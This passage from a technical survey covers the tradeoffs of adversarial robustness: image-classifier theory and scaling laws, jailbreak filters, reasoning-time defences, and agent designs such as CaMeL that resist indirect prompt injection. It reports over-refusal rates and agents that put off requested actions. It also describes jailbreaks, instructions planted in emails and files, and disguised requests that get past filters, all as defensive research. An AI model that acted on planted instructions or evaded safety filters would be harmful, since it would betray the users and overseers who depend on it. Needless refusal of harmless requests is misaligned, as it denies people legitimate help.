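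Under attack, the mistakes don't cancel. An adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.25 exploits every weight at once, including those that are pure noise. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 12,100. The average score becomes negative, and robust accuracy is about 28%.

A classifier that used $\theta^*$ as its weights would be almost perfect on both measures, because the same attack lowers its score only from 10,000 to 7,500 and the score's standard deviation is 600. There is no tradeoff here between the best accuracy and the best robustness. The one-example classifier is fragile because its weights are noisy, and averaging the weights from five examples raises robust accuracy to about 99%.

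The same calculation gives the general rule. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. As long as noise dominates the weights, a change of $\varepsilon$ per feature lowers the score by roughly $\varepsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which must stay below the average score of $d$. So $n$ must exceed roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

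No other learning method can do much better on this problem. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 50%, about the same as always answering "+1". (The expectation includes a random choice of $\theta^*$, since an algorithm with the right centre built in would need no data.) With only a few examples, the best possible estimate of $\theta^*$, $\bar z$, has small entries. Given those examples, new points from the two classes scatter around $\bar z$ and $-\bar z$. If every entry of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the adversary can shift both classes to scatter around zero without knowing which classifier it is attacking, and the examples then provide no way to tell the classes apart.

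The bound holds for every learning method, but only for this kind of data. In a second model from the same paper, every feature is exactly 1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough to train an accurate classifier, and linear classifiers again need about $\sqrt{d}$ examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example. Rounding therefore removes what the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) calls the "sample complexity gap", the difference between the numbers of examples that robust and ordinary learning need.

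Experiments on images agree with both parts of the theory. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and building a rounding step into the network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy. A CIFAR10 network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

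### A tradeoff that comes from too little data

Fresh examples improve both accuracy and robustness in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. Adversarial training instead adds altered copies of existing examples. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed that such copies can make a model less accurate even if every copy has the correct label and a perfectly accurate and robust model exists (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2020).

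Their theory concerns linear regression without noise, where the model has more coefficients than training examples. Many settings of the coefficients then fit the data exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. An example with three features shows the effect. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$ and the only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, whose answer is 1. The smallest coefficients that fit it give the model $\hat y = x_3$.

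Suppose an adversary can add $(1, 1, -1)$ to any input or subtract it. The true answer never changes, because the changes to $x_1$ and $x_3$ cancel. Robust training adds the altered copy $(1, 1, 0)$, also with the answer 1, and the smallest coefficients that fit both points give

$$\hat y = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + x_3.$$

The adversary can no longer affect the model's answer. But the altered copy only constrains the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to add up to 1. The learner set each to 1/2 because that keeps the sum of their squares small, so the model gives weight to $x_2$, which is irrelevant. If $x_2$ varies widely in the population, this mistake causes large errors. The table assumes independent features with mean zero, where $x_1$ follows a bell curve with variance 1 and $x_2$ has variance 10.

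| Model | Clean squared error | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: $x_3$ | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| With the altered copy: $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + x_3$ | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| With unlabelled data as well: $\tfrac{10}{11} x_1 + \tfrac{1}{11} x_2 + x_3$ | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first two rows show a tradeoff, although the true rule has zero error on both measures. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that fitting correctly labelled extra points can't raise the clean error if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the data are rich enough to determine every coefficient, so the tradeoff disappears with enough data. On CIFAR-10, they found that the difference in clean error between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks shrank as the labelled training set grew. But they also describe concurrent theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the difference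 first grows with more data and then vanishes, provided that the adversary is too weak to change the correct answer.

The third row comes from robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs because they are usually much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. The developer first trains an ordinary model, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on all the data. In the example, the unlabelled inputs supply the missing information that $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$. The method selects, from the models the adversary can't affect, the one whose predictions on those inputs are closest to the ordinary model's, so the selected model puts little weight on $x_2$. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its worst-case error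 equals its clean error.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, all with the same network design:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training, with unlabelled images | 91.8 | 58.5 |
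| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The unlabelled images raised both accuracies for both robust methods. They also reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, measured against an ordinary network trained on the same images, from 7.9 points to 4.6. So a good part of the loss in this experiment was due to a shortage of data. The remaining 4.6 points could come from a shortage that half a million images didn't fill, from the training method, or from a conflict built into the data.

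The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on the uncertainty set, the range of changes the adversary can make to an input. When the adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%.

### How large a smooth model has to be

Small changes to the input can't do much to a model whose output changes slowly. The Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

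$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x',$$

or, put differently, the steepest slope of the function $f$ anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model can't fit noisy data closely without being steep somewhere. For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 \le \sigma^2 - \kappa \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

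where the sign $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, whose variance $\sigma^2$ is the part of $y$ that nobody could predict from $x$.
- The model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, by a margin $\kappa$, so it has partly memorised the noise.
- The parameters have bounded size, and the model's output changes smoothly as they change.
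- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of populations that do. This means that every function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Bell-curve data in many dimensions have this property, as do points spread evenly over a sphere.

The last assumption makes noise hard to fit. Suppose the labels are coin flips. A smooth function is nearly constant over the population, so it can hardly be +1 on a random half of the points and −1 on the other half. For one fixed function, the chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$. That chance is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

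Suppose a model perfectly fits 100,000 points in 100 dimensions with coin-flip labels of −1 and +1, so that $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. With 100,000 parameters, one per point, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the output can swing from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.2. With a million parameters the constant is about 3, and with 10 million it is 1. The inputs have a typical length of 1 and lie about 1.4 apart, so no function could fit opposite labels on them with a constant much below 1.4. Adding parameters beyond about $nd$ therefore can't make the fit much smoother. Bubeck and Sellke showed that about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit by constructing a function that has a gentle bump of the right height at each training point and needs only $n(d+1)$ numbers.

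The figures in this example are not guarantees. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) derives explicit constants, and with these the guaranteed minimum for 100,000 parameters is below 0.01 instead of 10. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but at present the theorem describes how the bound scales with model size and gives no useful minimum for a network of ordinary size.

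The theorem also implies little about robust accuracy, for several reasons. The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, even if the function is steep only in regions so small that its average slope is negligible. The theorem uses Euclidean distance, while most benchmarks limit the change to each pixel. It gives the number of parameters a smooth model needs, but a model with that many may still not be smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network, one of which becomes robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$ while the other stays fragile at every size. Finally, the theorem doesn't apply to a model that doesn't memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could prevent memorisation by stopping training early, which experiments had already shown to help.

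Bubeck and Sellke called the link between training error, smoothness and robust test error "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) took up this problem and showed that a sufficiently smooth model that memorises noise must do worse against an adversary on new data than on its training data. The result only sets a minimum size for this gap, so it doesn't establish that smoother or larger models have higher robust accuracy.

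Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with real data in a discussion they described as highly speculative. They assumed that images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Under that assumption, the theorem implies that a robust MNIST model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy had climbed steeply at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, the theorem implies a need for 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

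*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the law's assumption about inputs and finds that $nd$ parameters may then be unnecessary. One of its bounds, $n^{1/d}$, doesn't depend on model size and is only 1.1 in the example above. Peter kept the original rate under weaker assumptions, including inputs that depend on one another over time and models with several outputs. He also describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that is more closely related to robust accuracy because it concerns the average distance from inputs to a classifier's decision boundary. For a classifier that fits all its training labels, this distance is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt{d})$, where $p$ measures the size of the class of classifiers and is at least $n$. A distance of order 1 therefore requires $p$ of about $n\sqrt{d}$, or 1 million in the example, compared with 10 million under Bubeck and Sellke's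 law.

### What extra computation buys

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because it searches for harmful changes to the inputs. With the usual ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much. Larger networks and more data have also improved results, but they multiply the computation again.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to measure the return on this spending. They varied the network's size (from 36 to 266 million parameters), the loss function, the number of search steps and the length of training, and gave some networks a million artificial images. They then took the best network at each level of computation and fitted the curve

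$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}.$$

On this curve, ten times the computation raises robust accuracy from 50% to about 51%. Going from 60% to 70% would take several million times as much, though that multiple is very uncertain because the exponent has only one significant digit. The fit has other weaknesses, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers one dataset and has no confidence intervals. The best network reached only 60.1%, and one that followed a published recipe scored 59.9%, compared with the 63.6% originally reported. Networks with the artificial images improved much faster with computation than networks without them, which suggests that a shortage of data was limiting the others.

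Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, removed most of that shortage. They generated up to 100 million artificial images with each of several image generators of differing quality, and trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters that saw almost every image only once. One of their three fits has the form

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

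where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. $B$ and $E$ both depend on the quality of the images.

The fits suggested that earlier record-holding networks were too large for their training data, and that with good images the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. A network of 79 million parameters trained according to this rule reached 71.6% robust accuracy, beating a previous leader with 267 million parameters that had used the same amount of computation. The best network reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy.

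The long-run prediction was much less encouraging. Robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect artificial images. Getting close to that limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate as 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their largest training runs used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extends the curve to about a billion times more computation than they tested, and the exact limit is uncertain. The part of the curve closer to their data is better supported, and it clearly shows small returns from more computation.

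The highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.3%, still well below the ceiling, though its newest models also date from 2024. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, reduced the memory that adversarial training takes. They started from networks already trained on ImageNet and adversarially trained only the roughly 5% of parameters that received the strongest training signal from attacked images. On one network design, this gave higher robust accuracy than adversarially training every parameter, and on two others it came close.

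The method needs less memory but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations, because the program still computes the training signal for the whole network. Its results are also far below the record. One adversarially fine-tuned network in the paper classified 43.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 20-step attack. The paper lists the large amount of resources adversarial training needs and the loss of clean accuracy as unsolved problems, which is consistent with the earlier scaling studies but doesn't test their predictions.

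### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the fitted curve is wrong or that some attacked images no longer have a right answer. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked images, and the three people then classified the originals.

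People did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's accuracy under the same assumption is 85.3%.

The study gives two figures for how many images the attack spoiled. The often-quoted 10% is the estimated human error, which includes careless mistakes and pictures that were hard to begin with. Bartoldson and colleagues also applied a stricter test, counting an image as still valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In about two-fifths of these, the attack had made the picture look like a different class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer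 as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Most of the network's failures were therefore on images that people could still recognise.

Three raters from the team that built the network are a small and possibly biased sample. The attack was also aimed at the network, so 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would do against an adversary trying to fool them. The match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck, because the curve extends so far beyond the data. The finding that some attacked images really change class is much more secure, because anyone can check it by looking at them.

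That finding weakens the assumption, built into robust accuracy, that no allowed change alters an image's true class. A change of 8/255 per pixel is enough to alter the true class of some CIFAR-10 images. The class separation that Yang and colleagues measured doesn't rule this out, because an attacked photograph of a horse can look like another animal while remaining far from every photograph of that animal in the dataset.

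## What robustness costs in language models and agents

When developers make a language model more robust, they track the harmless requests it refuses (over-refusal), the tasks it leaves undone, delay and extra computation. Clean accuracy, which robustness usually lowers in image classifiers, is a poor measure here because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. The usual limit on an attack against an image classifier, a fixed maximum change to each pixel, doesn't suit language models either.

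Researchers also have no agreed measure of the distance between two texts. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points out that adversarial training requires a known set of changes, and that for text nobody can search that set in advance. Developers can judge a wording once someone has written it, but they can't list every wording that attackers will try, so they have people or programs attack the system and count the successes.

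The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives harmful information it would normally refuse to give. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent (a language model that can use tools, such as an email account) reads them while working for someone else.

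### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic protects its Claude models from jailbreaks with two filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it and, after every word or piece of a word, estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If either filter's score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer. Both filters are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a written list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

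Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get an early version of their protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the system also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

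For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted subjects and changed how they set the thresholds. They first limited wrong refusals, for example to half a percentage point of extra refusals on one set of ordinary conversations, and then chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible within those limits. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the filters and fewer than 5% with them. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*.

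Those filters covered only chemical weapons. When the list also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, filters of the same kind wrongly refused more traffic, about 1.74%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe scores every conversation using a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. If the score is high, a separate filter reads the request and the answer together, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe wastes only a little computation, so its threshold can be low. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the filter.

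The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

| Design | Computation (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
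| A cheaper filter first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| A probe first, then a filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The newest design beats the last generation on computation, refusals and robustness, so the older filters were not on the tradeoff frontier. The saving in computation is the best supported of these gains. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The evidence for better robustness is weak, because testers found only one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the last generation's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck.

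None of these filters is provably robust, and each covers only the subjects on its list. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a participant in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak (a strategy that works on most forbidden questions) against the 2025 system. Experts outside the programme later found others against the design with two successive filters, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Disguising a request to get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two disguises tested by Cunningham and colleagues lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

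### A million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones

When almost every request is harmless, a filter that wrongly refuses only a tiny fraction of harmless requests still refuses many. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and one hundred harmful ones a day. The filter scores each request, and the service blocks those that score above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless requests and 5 for harmful ones.

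| Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | about 500 (0.05%) | about 4 | 16% |
| 2.67 | about 3,800 (0.38%) | about 1 | 2.5% |

Lowering the threshold catches about three more harmful requests but refuses 3,300 more harmless ones, roughly a thousand for each extra harmful request caught. At the 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's early version, the service would wrongly refuse about 440,000 requests a day to catch at most one more harmful request. Whether these tradeoffs are worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed request could do. A service might accept a thousand wrong refusals to stop one request for help with a nerve agent, but not to stop one insult.

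A better filter reduces both kinds of error. If training moved the centre for harmful requests from 5 to 6, a filter with a threshold of 3.29 would miss about one harmful request every three days, with no more wrong refusals than before.

The average miss rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. At the higher threshold, each harmful request has a 4.4% chance of getting through, so an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 18% at the lower threshold. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal.

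### Refusals by the model itself

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, which makes it wrongly refuse some harmless ones. They report how often this happens in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to a commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on potentially sensitive subjects in Anthropic's tests, compared with 0.13% for the earlier Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

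The 2026 model cards describe further progress on over-refusal, with one exception. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card reports very low rates on subjects that its usage policy covers, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 puts that model's rate among the lowest of any recent model. But on coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold on the same filter would have both effects.

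Refusal rates from different tests aren't comparable, because nobody has settled which harmless requests to count. On the public leaderboard *RefusalBench*, refusal rates on benign prompts range from 0% for several models to 33% for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard sorts its prompts into benign, borderline and dual-use, so even the benign ones are probably close to forbidden subjects. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of benign prompts and 82% of dual-use prompts, while Opus 4.6 refused all the dual-use prompts.

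### Longer reasoning before an answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can let it write more of them without needing a list of possible attacks. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks in the study.

Many of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model received an arithmetic problem and a passage it was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that passage and succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

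Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The team then tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four. At the lowest level, 36% of these transferred prompts worked, compared with 21%, 20% and 19% at the top three levels, so most of the benefit in this test came from the first increases in reasoning.

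Longer reasoning takes more computation and time, and a developer who can't tell which requests are attacks has to use it on harmless ones too. Zaremba and colleagues stress that it also improves ordinary answers, whereas most defences make them worse. However, it may still affect refusals. According to the commentary on Opus 4.5, the model refused harmless requests more often when it used extended reasoning.

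Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness, and it helps only where the rule is clear. When requests sought information with both good and bad uses, attackers succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Even human judges often disagreed about whether such answers broke the rules. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

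The effect of longer reasoning on robustness also depends on whether attackers can see the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning made smaller open-source models more robust too when the reasoning was hidden, but consistently less robust when attackers could read the intermediate steps.

### Agents that keep untrusted text away from decisions

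Filters and reasoning both rely on a model to recognise an attack. An alternative is to design an agent so that untrusted text has little power even if it fools the model. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known example, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it clearly.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him when a meeting starts.

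1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the messages, and writes a short program: fetch the messages, extract Bob's address, send him the time.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks those records and allows or refuses the action.

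Instructions planted in the messages can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it was never given them. They can still make the quarantined model return a wrong address, which the policy has to guard against. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient. This rule would block an attacker's address, but it would also block Bob's real one, because both came from the same untrusted messages.

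Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the tasks that an agent can complete without seeing any data. Let $[\![t]\!](d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete task $t$ when the stored data are $d$. The task is data independent if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. "Do the tasks on my to-do list" fails this test, since the right actions depend on the list. CaMeL can handle some such tasks by writing a program with branches, but the privileged model has to foresee each branch. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 study of agents that operate a desktop computer, the average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the office and banking tasks on which researchers usually test CaMeL.

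AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts, and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which an adapted version of the CaMeL defense stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured how much of the loss comes from the policy checks by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the checks on and off. It also compared CaMeL with the paper's own agent, Randori. The attack column combines all completed runs with both language models.

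| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 (%) | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7 | 70.8 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, checks on | 75.0 | 64.6 | 2 of 864 |

With only 16 tasks, each percentage is uncertain by about 20 points or more in either direction, but the drop when the checks are turned on is large for both models. Separating the two models stopped over 99% of the attacks by itself. Adding the checks stopped the remaining five attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

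This tradeoff looks poor partly because the benchmark averages over a fixed list of attacks. In two-thirds of the pairings, the attack needs an action that would never appear in the program for the user's task, so separation alone defeats it. An attacker who understood CaMeL would focus on the other third, where the checks matter more.

Agents can still complete more tasks under Randori because it lets the program declare, before the agent reads any outside data, which untrusted values it will accept. Both attacks that succeeded against it were on a task where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file that an attacker could change. Garby and colleagues think no defence based only on where data came from can handle such cases.

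The choice of policy can matter as much as the design of the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo using the same enforcement software. Agents completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under a policy that forbids every consequential action once untrusted content enters their context, and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under either policy, so the blanket ban was much stricter than necessary on this benchmark.

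Filters can reduce performance just as much in agents. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a detector for planted instructions cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%, while repeating the user's request raised it to 69.9%. Defences don't cause all the failures in such figures. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text overwrites information that the task needs, so no agent could succeed.

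An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it doesn't act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that turns text into images. It recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo under the default instructions, but the agents often put off financial actions when the request left out details.

CaMeL protects only the information flows that its interpreter tracks. Garby and colleagues found untracked flows through which secrets could leak, and CaMeL has no formal proof that would rule them out. Its protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three CaMeL agents and showed that text one agent treated as untrusted could reach the next as a trusted instruction. The paper's remedy, sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, reduced attack success to 0.0%, compared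 with 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 12.9% without CaMeL.

### Whether more capable models avoid the cost

The best evidence that robustness improves with capability, without separate effort from developers, is OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning improves both ordinary answers and resistance to attack. But *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues, from tests on several models and kinds of attack, that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training. On that account, the gain still depends on resources the developer spent earlier on robustness, and the scaling laws for adversarial training suggest that it requires a lot of them.

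Other forms of capability have helped less. Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with more computation did worse on jailbreak benchmarks. In Anthropic's tests, its 2026 model Mythos 5 was about as vulnerable to attacks on agents as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also still puts filters around its models, which suggests that training alone doesn't make them robust enough.

The evidence for protected agents is more favourable, but two results seem to conflict. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five language models and found that their protocol reduced task completion less as the models became more capable, with only a modest loss for the strongest. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's checks limited two quite different models to the same completion rate, 37.5%. The results probably differ because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their agents without any policy on tool use.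 A more capable model can recover lost tasks by writing a working program without seeing the data, but it can't complete a task that a policy forbids unless someone changes the policy.

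## Controllers and policies tuned for average performance

A controller designed to optimise average performance can be very robust or extremely fragile, depending on what its sensors measure. Control theorists worked this out in the 1970s for linear systems, where they could calculate exactly how much modelling error a feedback loop tolerates. For camera-guided vehicles, Go programs and robot arms with learned parts, researchers mostly have to determine robustness by testing.

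### An optimal controller with guaranteed margins

Engineers call the system they want to control the plant. Its state $x$ is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that together with future inputs determines how the plant will behave. The controller chooses the input $u$. For a linear plant, a common goal is to minimise

$$\int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\big)\,dt \qquad \text{where} \qquad \dot x = Ax + Bu.$$

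Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $A$ and $B$ describe the plant, and $Q$ and $R$ weight deviations and control effort. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimizes the objective when sensors measure the whole state. It multiplies the state by a fixed matrix: $u = -Kx$.

This cost doesn't include robustness, but the LQR is still quite robust. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture handout, states that with a single input, the loop stays stable if the true plant's response is the model's multiplied by a complex number $\mu$ whose real part is at least 1/2. This guarantee requires that the weights in $Q$ and $R$ be positive and that the cost have no terms that mix $x$ and $u$.

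This condition gives two stability margins. If $\mu$ is a real number, the actuator is stronger or weaker than the model assumes, and the loop stays stable at any strength from half the modelled value upward. If $\mu$ has size 1 and angle $\varphi$, the response lags by $\varphi$. The real part of $\mu$ is then $\cos\varphi$, which is at least 1/2 for lags of up to 60 degrees, so the loop stays stable over that range.

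A plant with one state shows where the limits come from. Let $\dot x = x + u$, so deviations grow without control, and let the cost be $qx^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller is $u = -Kx$ with $K = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$. If the actuator has $m$ times its modelled strength, the loop follows $\dot x = (1 - mK)x$, which is stable when $m$ exceeds $1/K$. As $q$ approaches zero, $K$ approaches 2 and the limit approaches 1/2, so no general guarantee can extend below 1/2.

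The guarantee holds only for a particular uncertainty set. Sixty degrees of phase is a sixth of a cycle, which corresponds to a shorter delay in a faster loop. With time in seconds, the example tolerates a delay of about 0.6 seconds when $K$ is 2 but only 0.016 seconds when $K$ is 100, even though its phase margin has grown to 89 degrees. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the plant's individual coefficients, which engineers treat separately as structured uncertainty.

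### Doyle's example

Sensors rarely measure the whole state. In MIT's magnetic levitation experiment, they measure only two of the three state variables. Every measurement also contains noise, which gets much worse if the controller calculates a missing velocity by differentiating a measured position.

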